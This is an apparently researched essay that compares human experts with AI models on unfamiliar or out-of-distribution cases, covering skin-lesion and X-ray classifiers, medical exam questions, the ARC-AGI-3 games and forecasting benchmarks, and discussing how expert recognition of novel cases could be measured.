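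On the not-trained images, the dermatologists' interval runs from 17% to 35%, so even its low end is well above the algorithms' scores. But their score of 26% is still poor, since picking one of nine categories at random would be right 11% of the time. The score measures how well they could tell from a magnified photograph that a condition wasn't on the list of eight. It doesn't measure whether they recognise something new to them, because they knew most of these conditions, which included eczema and psoriasis.

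The three algorithms that did best overall almost never used the not-trained label correctly. The scoring may be part of the reason. The organisers ranked teams by average accuracy over the nine categories, so a team lost at most 11 points by ignoring the not-trained category but risked losing points in the other eight if it used the label freely.

On the full set of 8,238 test images, the top 25 algorithms gave the not-trained label to 11% of the not-trained images on average. They also gave it to 8% of squamous cell carcinomas and 7% of actinic keratoses, so the label was weak evidence that a lesion was outside the trained categories. The dermatologists had a higher AUROC for this label than the algorithms, so their advantage didn't come only from using it more often.

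The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the not-trained images as one of the three cancers (32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma). They gave one of these cancer labels to 57% of scars, 53% of normal variations in skin colour, 48% of inflammatory diseases, 39% of benign growths and 30% of infections. Most of the colour variations mislabelled as cancer were labelled melanoma, the most dangerous of the three.

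Combalia and colleagues warn that doctors who followed these labels would perform unnecessary biopsies on nearly half of such patients. They give no matching figure for the dermatologists, who misclassified 74% of the not-trained images. Whether an error leads to a biopsy depends on the wrong label chosen, since a patient whose psoriasis is labelled basal cell carcinoma will probably have one, but not if it is labelled benign keratosis. The 47% is good evidence that the algorithms were unsafe to use alone, but it doesn't show how many unnecessary biopsies the dermatologists would have avoided.

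The algorithms in the challenge also did badly on less extreme kinds of unfamiliar cases, such as unusual examples of diseases they were trained on. The top 25 algorithms recognised 82% of moles without a crust but only 35% of moles with one, and 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of unpigmented ones. In one part of the Vienna collection, they got 99% of moles right but none of the melanomas, probably because the training images from that source were nearly all moles. Combalia and colleagues don't break down the dermatologists' scores by these features, so it isn't known whether crusts misled them too.

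In the challenge's best-known drop, the best algorithm scored 82.0% on test images from Vienna and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. The drop does not come from a new source, because both hospitals had supplied training images. But the Barcelona images were closer to the mixed quality of everyday practice, and they included diseases absent from the training images.

### Rare diseases

Radiologists have argued that they will stay useful because they know the many rare diseases that models have few examples of. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing 227 radiologists with a model called CheXzero on 79 conditions that can appear on a chest X-ray. CheXzero learned from 377,000 X-rays and their accompanying written reports, without labels for individual diseases. To test for a condition, the researchers give CheXzero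 one phrase describing the condition as present and another describing it as absent, and the model scores which fits the image better. It can therefore produce a score for any condition that can be described in words.

The test used 324 cases from Stanford. Each radiologist read about 46 of them and estimated the probability of every condition. Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average estimate of a panel of chest specialists. Their measure, concordance, is the probability that a radiologist or model ranks two patients in the same order as the panel. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. CheXzero averaged 0.67 across the 79 conditions, and the radiologists averaged 0.58.

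An older model, CheXpert, scored 0.72 but covered only 12 conditions. If it has to guess on the other 67, its average falls to about 0.53. Among those 12 conditions, CheXpert did much worse on the rarest four, while CheXzero outscored the radiologists on rare, moderately common and common conditions.

Rarity is a poor measure of unfamiliarity here. CheXzero learned from about 227,000 reports, so a condition that doctors mention in one report in a thousand would appear in about 227 of them. That makes it in-distribution for CheXzero, and a radiologist with a long career has probably seen it too. The study is good evidence that a model can learn from scarce examples without special labels, but it doesn't show how the model performs on conditions absent from the reports.

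A panel of specialists is a reasonable reference where no definitive test exists, but a model that shares the panel's mistakes gets credit for them. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no patient more than a 50% chance of having the condition. The scores for those conditions depend on whether a radiologist ranks a patient with a 4% risk above one with a 1% risk, a distinction that would rarely change what she does.

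Ties make this harder for people. Concordance counts a tie as half right, so a radiologist who gives all 46 patients a 0% chance of some rare disease scores 0.5, the same as guessing, even if none of them has it. Suppose she instead picks out the six likeliest patients, ranks them exactly as the panel does and gives the other 40 a 0% chance. Of the 1,035 possible pairs, she gets 255 right and ties on 780, so she scores 0.62, still below CheXzero's average. A model that gives every image a slightly different score has few ties. Agarwal and colleagues chose concordance because it still works for rare conditions, and they warn that some of their conclusions change under another measure. They also note that to turn the model's ranking into decisions, a hospital would have to choose a threshold for each disease, which is hard when there are few cases to set it with.

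On rare skin tumours, by contrast, dermatologists did better than the model. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *The art of diagnosing rare skin tumors*, gave 200 images of such tumours to a model already on the market and to an international panel of dermatologists. The AUROC for telling malignant tumours from benign ones was 0.839 for the dermatologists and 0.634 for the model. The dermatologists correctly classified 80% of the malignant tumours and 65% of the benign ones, compared with 67% and 56% for the model. Seeing the model's answers didn't change the dermatologists' AUROC.

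But the dermatologists in this comparison also had close-up photographs and information about the patient, while the model had only the magnified image. *Assessment of deep neural networks* shows how much such a difference can matter. On 10,315 cases, the doctors who had treated the patients named the right condition 65.4% of the time, averaged across conditions, compared with 42.6% for an algorithm. In a reader test, 44 dermatologists judging cases from images were about as good as the algorithm at recognising cancer. Recognising cancer is also simpler than naming the exact disease, so the difference in information may not explain the whole change. Still, some of the dermatologists' lead on rare tumours in the first comparison probably came from what they knew about the patient.

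### A realistic mix of common and rare skin lesions

In a larger study, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and atypical tumours alongside common lesions. In 1,092 test runs, 652 physicians each diagnosed samples of 100 cases, choosing among nine categories. The researchers compared the physicians with an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on a broad collection of images so that it can be used for many tasks).

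| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with under 3 years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The most experienced physicians beat the best model by two points, but they had more information than it did. They beat the version of PanDerm that also used the ordinary photographs and patient data by eight points. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers think a distribution shift is the likely reason the extra material made PanDerm worse. Its training photographs were close-ups, while the test photographs were taken from farther away and showed more of the surroundings. If so, people benefited from the same photographs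 that lowered the model's accuracy, but confirming this would require an experiment with close-ups of the same patients.

These percentages combine common and rare lesions, so they don't show who did better on the rare ones. If rare tumours were a small part of each sample, experts could have led by ten points on them but by only two overall. Practical Dermatology reports that the researchers list rare and atypical lesions among the models' current limitations. The researchers also noticed that many of the cancers both versions of PanDerm missed were on the hands and feet, and they suspect that public training collections contain too few melanomas on those areas. Heinlein and colleagues found the same weakness in a different model, which makes a gap in the training data a more plausible explanation than chance.

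The model did better when the only question was whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the image-only version of PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians. The model correctly classified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians. These figures imply that the model found about 70% of malignant lesions and the average physician about 65%. The most experienced physicians found more malignant lesions than the model or the average physician, though The ASCO Post gives no separate figure. A clinic that wants fewer needless biopsies might therefore prefer the model, but a patient most worried about a missed cancer would do better with the most experienced dermatologist.

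Most of the physicians in the study were French, and few of the patients had dark skin. The physicians and the classifier might both perform differently on another mix of patients.

### A hip-fracture model that missed an obvious fracture

A model can beat experts on average and still fail on a case that any of them would get right. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a model built from 45,786 hip X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model and five radiologists read 400 new X-rays from the same hospital, half of them with fractures. The model's AUROC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969.

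Part of the model's lead came from how the researchers scored uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and the main analysis counted this as failing to find it. When the researchers counted these answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that included the model's score. The second comparison is arguably fairer for judging who would overlook a broken hip, because an extra scan in an emergency department delays the diagnosis but doesn't miss the fracture.

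The researchers then audited the model by looking for patterns in its ten errors. One was a badly displaced fracture, which Oakden-Rayner calls "extremely obvious" in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*. The model had a near-perfect AUROC on fractures with moderate or severe displacement, so the missed one probably still scored higher than nearly all the healthy hips, even though it fell below the threshold for calling a fracture.

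Three more errors came from six patients whose bones looked abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease, which disturbs bone structure. The model's error rate was 50% for these six, compared with 2.5% overall. With so few patients, the true rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The researchers don't give the radiologists' error rate on the same six, so the audit shows a risk in the model but doesn't show that people would have avoided it.

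Neither failure was on an out-of-distribution (OOD) case by the definition used for the skin challenge, because the patients came from the hospital that supplied the training images, and displaced fractures are common there. The errors show that a model with an excellent average score can still fail on a case that is in-distribution and easy for people.

The test that actually changed the population used 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUROC was still high, at 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide the model found only 75% of fractures, down from 95.5%. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to find 97% of them, and the model then wrongly flagged about 12% of healthy hips. No radiologists read the Stanford X-rays. A comparison based on AUROC alone would have shown hardly any loss, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the model clinically unusable at its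 original threshold.

### Everyday objects

Reading skin lesions and X-rays takes training, but almost anyone can recognise everyday objects, so studies of object recognition can test people who are familiar with every category. On the newly collected ImageNet photographs, the people trained by Shankar and colleagues lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy, while the models lost several. This difference was larger for objects than for animals. On the 590 object categories, people beat the best model by 4% on the original photographs and 10% on the new ones.

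Later work casts some doubt on the size of the models' losses. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models and found they scored about 6% to 14% lower on the new photographs when only one label counted as correct. The gap narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted, and the paper concludes that most of the drop comes from the scoring. The scoring can't fully explain the earlier result, because Shankar and colleagues also accepted any valid label and the models still lost more than the people did.

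When researchers select images that models find hard, they can also pick up images with wrong labels. Guo took new photographs that one group of models had failed on and gave them to 36 other models. The second group averaged 23% accuracy on all of these photographs, but 45% on those whose labels had passed a check. A person who named the object correctly would also be marked wrong on the mislabelled photographs.

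The most extensive comparison is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or blur. Ninety people in a darkened laboratory sorted the images into 16 everyday categories, making 85,120 judgements in total. The researchers gave the same images to 52 models.

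Standard models trained on about a million ImageNet photographs did worse than people, but the best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. The size of the training collection made the biggest difference, and the strongest models were trained on between 14 million and 940 million images. Some models were trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool them, and the more of this training they had, the worse they performed on ordinary distortions. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

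Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that stopped them from processing it further. This was meant to make the comparison fair to models that process an image in a single pass. The best models therefore beat people who had only glimpsed each image, and people who could study a blurred photograph for ten seconds might do better.

The larger collections also change what counts as unfamiliar. The 17 sets were designed to be OOD for models trained on ImageNet photographs, but a collection of 940 million images may well contain drawings, silhouettes and blurred pictures. A model that does well on sketches may then have learned from sketches. The gap may therefore have closed because the training data included such images, rather than because models became better at handling what they had never seen. This distinction doesn't matter to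 someone who only needs a model that can classify sketches.

People and models can also be equally accurate but fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measured how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong, then corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each is right on 80% of images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

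By this measure, models mostly made the same errors, even when trained in very different ways, and people's errors differed from the models'. Training on more images brought the models' errors closer to people's on some of the 17 sets but not all. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a strange image would therefore probably gain more from a person than from a second model, even if the person is no more accurate than the first model.

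## Language models and people on altered, new and future cases

Few cases are clearly unfamiliar to a large language model, a network trained to continue text, because its training data probably describe almost any disease, however rare. Researchers therefore alter a known case so that the usual answer is wrong, invent a case unlike anything published, or ask about an event that hasn't happened yet. Models also improve so quickly that a comparison from 2025 may not hold for a model released a year later.

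### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models score very highly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason their way to the answers or match patterns from their training data. In 100 of the questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions.

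In one question, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". The altered version has the same patient and wrong options, but replaces "Reassurance" with "none of the other answers". A doctor who knows that the patient only needs reassurance should reject the other options and choose the new one.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
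| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table, but its text attributes three of the drops to different models. The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The results are imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

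Bedi and colleagues conclude that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in a clinic, where unusual patients are common. But removing the right answer also makes a question harder, because a student can no longer pick whichever option fits best and has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. No physicians took the altered questions, so nobody can correct for the extra difficulty the way Shankar and colleagues did for photographs.

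Another problem with the design is that "none of the other answers" was correct on all 68 altered questions. Someone who always chose it would score 100% without reading the case, while anyone who distrusted it, perhaps because exam writers often use it as filler, would do badly despite knowing the medicine. A better test would include physicians and mix in questions where the option appears but is wrong.

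No known study has retested newer models on these 68 questions. Other tests suggest that newer models still had weaknesses that their high exam scores did not reveal. *The illusion of readiness* (2025) evaluated six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. The models often changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt's wording, and often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image the question was about.

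### Questions that punish habit

The Einstellung effect is psychologists' term for a familiar method stopping someone from seeing a better one. The medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (M-ARC) contains questions that exploit this effect. A question of this kind might describe a drowsy patient who takes a drug that slows clotting, a combination that usually suggests bleeding in the brain, and then mention a normal brain scan taken after the drowsiness began. Someone answering from habit would still diagnose a bleed.

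*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that models did poorly on M-ARC compared with physicians. The models tested in 2025 included OpenAI's o1 and versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They often lacked medical common sense, invented facts and were overconfident. Unlike the altered exam questions, M-ARC was also given to physicians, so the models' low scores can't be explained simply by the questions being hard for everyone.

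The comparison may still favour physicians, because the questions targeted a suspected weakness of language models. Questions that targeted typical human mistakes, such as losing track of a long list of drug interactions, might have favoured the models. M-ARC is good evidence that the weakness existed, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness would matter among ordinary patients.

The physicians' lead on M-ARC did not last. In later tests, stronger reasoning models fell into the traps less often than weaker ones and reached human-level scores. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the five best models were right 55% to 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models were better overall, because those questions were selected for physicians' low scores. Some of the newer models' gain may have come from having M-ARC questions, or discussions of them, in their training data.

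Models may still have this weakness. *MedEinst* (2026), another benchmark built on the Einstellung effect, alters diagnostic cases so that a statistical shortcut leads to the wrong diagnosis. In its tests, leading models did well on the original cases but were still highly susceptible to the shortcuts. A model can therefore pass one set of trick questions and fail another, so a hospital should be wary of treating either result as a general measure of flexibility.

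### Games that nobody has played

Altered medical questions still use familiar medicine. A stricter test would use cases that neither people nor models have seen, so that neither starts with more relevant experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, tried to do this with 135 small computer games, described in its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Players can press a few keys or click on a square. They get no instructions, so they have to work out from the results of their moves what the objects do and what counts as winning. The early levels are easy, and the later ones require players to combine what they have learned.

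The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and anything close to an existing video game. They also checked the games against one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. The 110 private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

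The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the model took a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

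A model can complete several levels of a game and still get a low score. Suppose it completes the first two of five levels but takes twice as many actions as the median person. It scores 25% on each, and its score for the game is (1 + 2) × 25% ÷ 15, or 5%. A person who completed the same two levels at the median pace would score 20%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best model score, 0.50%. That figure reflects a later change in the scoring. The best score first reported was 0.37%, for a Google model, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation contrasted these scores with its finding that people can solve 100% of the games.

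### What "people solve all of them" means

The 100% is the share of games that people solved, not the typical player's score. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. It revised or discarded games that were too hard for people, so the 100% is partly a result of this selection.

Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results of 342 attempts at the public games, and players solved every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

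OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the rule used to score models. OpenAI had an interest in making the human score look modest, but 48% is consistent with a completion rate of 42%. The private games are harder, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

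The testers were members of the public in San Francisco, whom the foundation did not select for any skill. It paid each of them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Professional puzzle designers or programmers might well have done better, although nobody could already be an expert in these new games. The results compare models with ordinary people learning something new, so they can't show how a model compares with a dermatologist or a loan officer on unfamiliar cases in that expert's own field.

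### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

The models' scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the private games used to test commercial models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three used the standard version of the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves.

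Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what they retain from earlier moves. After each move, the Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. In a long enough game, it also drops the oldest messages. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

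Most of Astra's lost points on the Standard harness therefore seem to come from poor memory between moves. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far more than it scored at the highest setting with the Standard harness. OpenAI had found the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

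The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models, because the Standard harness treats every company's models alike. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The 99.9% is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago without having to write it down.

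A model's score can reflect reasoning built into its harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for the public games, and on a variant of one game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game the score was 0% with or without the harness. People devised the harness's strategies, which worked only on games like those they had in mind. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter relies on such general settings.

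With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison more demanding. The large lead people had on this benchmark in March had disappeared within about six months.

### Are the games still new?

A new game can still belong to a familiar genre. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured squares. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some of those puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model still used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, so its training data probably included many puzzles of this kind.

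A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. It can have a model generate many similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that a program confirms are right. After millions of these, the private puzzles would be close to ones the model had already practised. They would have become nearly in-distribution by the definitions used for image classifiers.

The same may apply to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers have known their format since a preview in July 2025, and Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus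 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning says one would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, but Witness can't show what the training data contained. The human players also had relevant experience, since most adults have seen video games. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best models can now learn the rules of a new game of this type at least as efficiently as ordinary people. It is less clear how far this extends to other unfamiliar problems. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and players can restart a level, whereas a doctor treating an unknown disease can't start over with the same patient.

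### Predicting events that haven't happened

*ForecastBench* (2024) tests models only on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the models cannot have memorised them. It asks for probabilities and scores them as the outcomes become known. At first, the models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting public events.

By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for current news. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close.

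Noise could hide a small difference between "statistically indistinguishable" results. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they didn't answer the questions that the newest systems did. The organisers have to extrapolate how well the superforecasters would have done, which becomes less reliable each year. They planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

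The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same months. In its tournament from January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots answered. The organisers chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared those bots' combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast. The bots could not see the professionals' answers.

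For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about −18.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 |
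| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, these scores would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a 49% chance in 2025 and a 59% chance in 2026 where the professionals gave it 60%. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. The professionals' lead remained when forecasts were combined, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

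The early finding that expert forecasters clearly beat models therefore does not hold for newer models, although the two sources differ slightly on who is ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and outside research, still places the bots above the general public and below the best forecasters. The Metaculus tournament ended in the spring, and the best of its in-house bots used GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show how models released since then compare.

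The people in these comparisons are experts at forecasting rather than at the subject of each question, which may make them harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, notes that even subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. But a model that ties with superforecasters on a question about an epidemic wouldn't necessarily tie with epidemiologists, who might be worse at stating probabilities but know more about how a new disease behaves.

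### An unknown outcome can still be ordinary

One question in the Metaculus tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Nobody knew the answer, but forecasters could learn from years of earlier quarters, so the question was probably close to in-distribution in the sense used for image classifiers. A question about the first months of a disease unlike any known one would be much further from past experience, even if both outcomes became known on the same day.

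Many forecasting questions resemble the Tesla question. One of ForecastBench's two question types, called dataset questions, comes from regularly updated series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. *AIA Forecaster* criticises ForecastBench for including the ratings of professional chess players, and Metaculus for including podcast rankings. A language model can look up past values, work out how much they usually change and give a sensible probability. Simple formulas have also long done well on such questions.

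ForecastBench's other questions, called market questions, come from prediction sites and more often concern one-off events. The systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time a named system had done so. This result is better evidence about unfamiliar events than a win on share prices, but a one-off event may still have close precedents. For example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March 2026. OpenAI had never filed for one before, but many other companies had gone public.

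The standard instructions for Metaculus's in-house bots include giving extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions and should raise a bot's average score, but it fails in the rare cases that matter most for judging forecasters on unfamiliar events, where something has changed so much that the past is no longer a guide.

An average over all questions can hide such a difference. Suppose models' Brier scores are 0.01 lower (better) than people's on each of 90 ordinary questions, but 0.09 higher on each of 10 questions about events with no close precedent. The models and people would then have the same average score. A hospital or government worried about unprecedented events would want to know the results on those 10 questions, and from the overall average it could wrongly conclude that models predict such events as well as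 people do.

To find out, organisers could ask independent judges to rate how closely each question resembles past events, then score the familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. The judges would have to rate the questions before the outcomes are known. Otherwise they would tend to call an ordinary question unprecedented because its outcome was surprising.

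## Why experts' recognition of unfamiliar cases is hard to measure

To measure how well experts recognise unfamiliar cases, researchers need to know which cases are new to each expert, how many of those she flags, and how many familiar cases she flags by mistake. None of the comparisons between experts and models described so far provides all of this information about the experts. Rating how unusual each forecasting question is would show how well people forecast unprecedented events, but not whether a forecaster notices that a question is outside her experience.

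### No record of what an expert has seen

Researchers can't calculate a hit rate without a record of what each dermatologist has seen. Suppose 20 dermatologists look at a photograph of a rare infection and 12 of them flag it as unfamiliar. If it is new to all of them, the hit rate is 60%. But suppose 8 of them have seen the infection before. If those 8 are the ones who didn't flag it, the other 12 all did, and the hit rate is 100%. If all 8 flagged it, only 4 of the other 12 did, and the hit rate is 33%.

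Researchers can ask the dermatologists which conditions they have seen. They should ask some weeks before the test and hide the rare conditions in a long list of common ones, so that the questions don't reveal what will be tested. They can then classify each photograph as familiar or unfamiliar for each dermatologist separately. The answers will contain errors, because a doctor may have forgotten a patient or seen the disease and misdiagnosed it.

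Researchers can fully control what people have seen only when they teach them something invented. The psychiatrist Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, describes experiments with artificial grammars, in which strings of letters follow hidden rules. For example, p might always come just before c. The researchers choose every string, so they know what each person has seen. With practice, people learn to tell correct strings from incorrect ones, but this skill has little relation to how well they can describe the rules. This suggests that people learn things from experience that they can't report and that no questionnaire would detect. But participants in these experiments have nothing like a doctor's years of practice.

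The dermatologists' score of 26% on the not-trained images doesn't measure how well they recognise unfamiliar cases, because the organisers of the skin challenge defined unfamiliarity only by what the algorithms had been trained on. A dermatologist who recognised psoriasis and chose "not trained" scored a point, while one who had never seen the condition and chose the closest of the eight diseases scored nothing. The dermatologists also had no practice with the "not trained" label, because Combalia and colleagues took all the practice images from the training collection. A better test would ask dermatologists what condition each image shows and whether they have seen it before.

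### Answer sheets that leave no way to hold back

A doctor who is unsure can order a test, ask a colleague, wait a week or refer the patient. An answer sheet that lists only nine diagnoses records none of this. Two dermatologists might both tick "benign keratosis" for an odd lesion, even though in the clinic one would have sent the patient home and the other taken a biopsy.

Luchins objects that experiments on medical judgement present a single decision with a few options, whereas a clinician's greater problem is often knowing when and how to reduce a patient's situation to such a decision. This limitation matters most for unfamiliar cases, where the right answer may be that none of the options fits.

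Researchers can add the missing actions to the answer sheet, but each needs a penalty, or a cautious doctor will order every test for every patient. They also have to account for how often doctors order tests or make referrals for familiar problems. If doctors refer 70% of patients whose disease is new to them and 65% of patients with equally difficult but familiar diseases, unfamiliarity accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Without the second group, the 70% would look like good recognition.

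### Experts who know that odd cases are coming

People look for odd cases if someone tells them to expect some. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, on a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When the researchers asked afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) had not noticed signs of breast cancer. They later showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists, with a checklist that included "a breast mass", and only one missed it.

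The second group worked online and included a larger share of fully trained radiologists, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. But training is an unlikely explanation, because years of experience didn't predict who in the first group missed the mass.

A similar effect appears in routine work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

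Instructions don't always make such a difference. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were either kidney donors or liver donors. They found 44% of the abnormalities on average, with no significant difference between the organ they had heard about and the other. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to find problems unrelated to the reason for the scan, so an abnormal liver would not be a complete surprise.

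A researcher can surprise each expert only once. Once experts notice an odd item or answer a question about one, they start looking for others. Each expert therefore provides only one yes-or-no result, enough to estimate a group's hit rate but not an individual's. Even the group estimate is imprecise, since the true rate behind the 66% could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 78%. A model that keeps no memory between cases can judge a thousand odd scans without the earlier ones affecting its later judgments, so researchers can measure its hit rate far more precisely than any doctor's.

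The wording of the question also changes the result. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. 4 of the 32 said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 reported the screw or the nerve when the researchers asked about them specifically. Some may have seen these things without thinking they were unusual, or the specific questions may have prompted them to say yes. Asking about an object that wasn't there would show how often people agree with a suggestion.

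The best available design is to show experts a series of ordinary cases, end it with an odd one without warning, and ask an open question about that case before asking specific ones. This requires many experts, plus a second group who know what to look for, to confirm that the oddity was visible.

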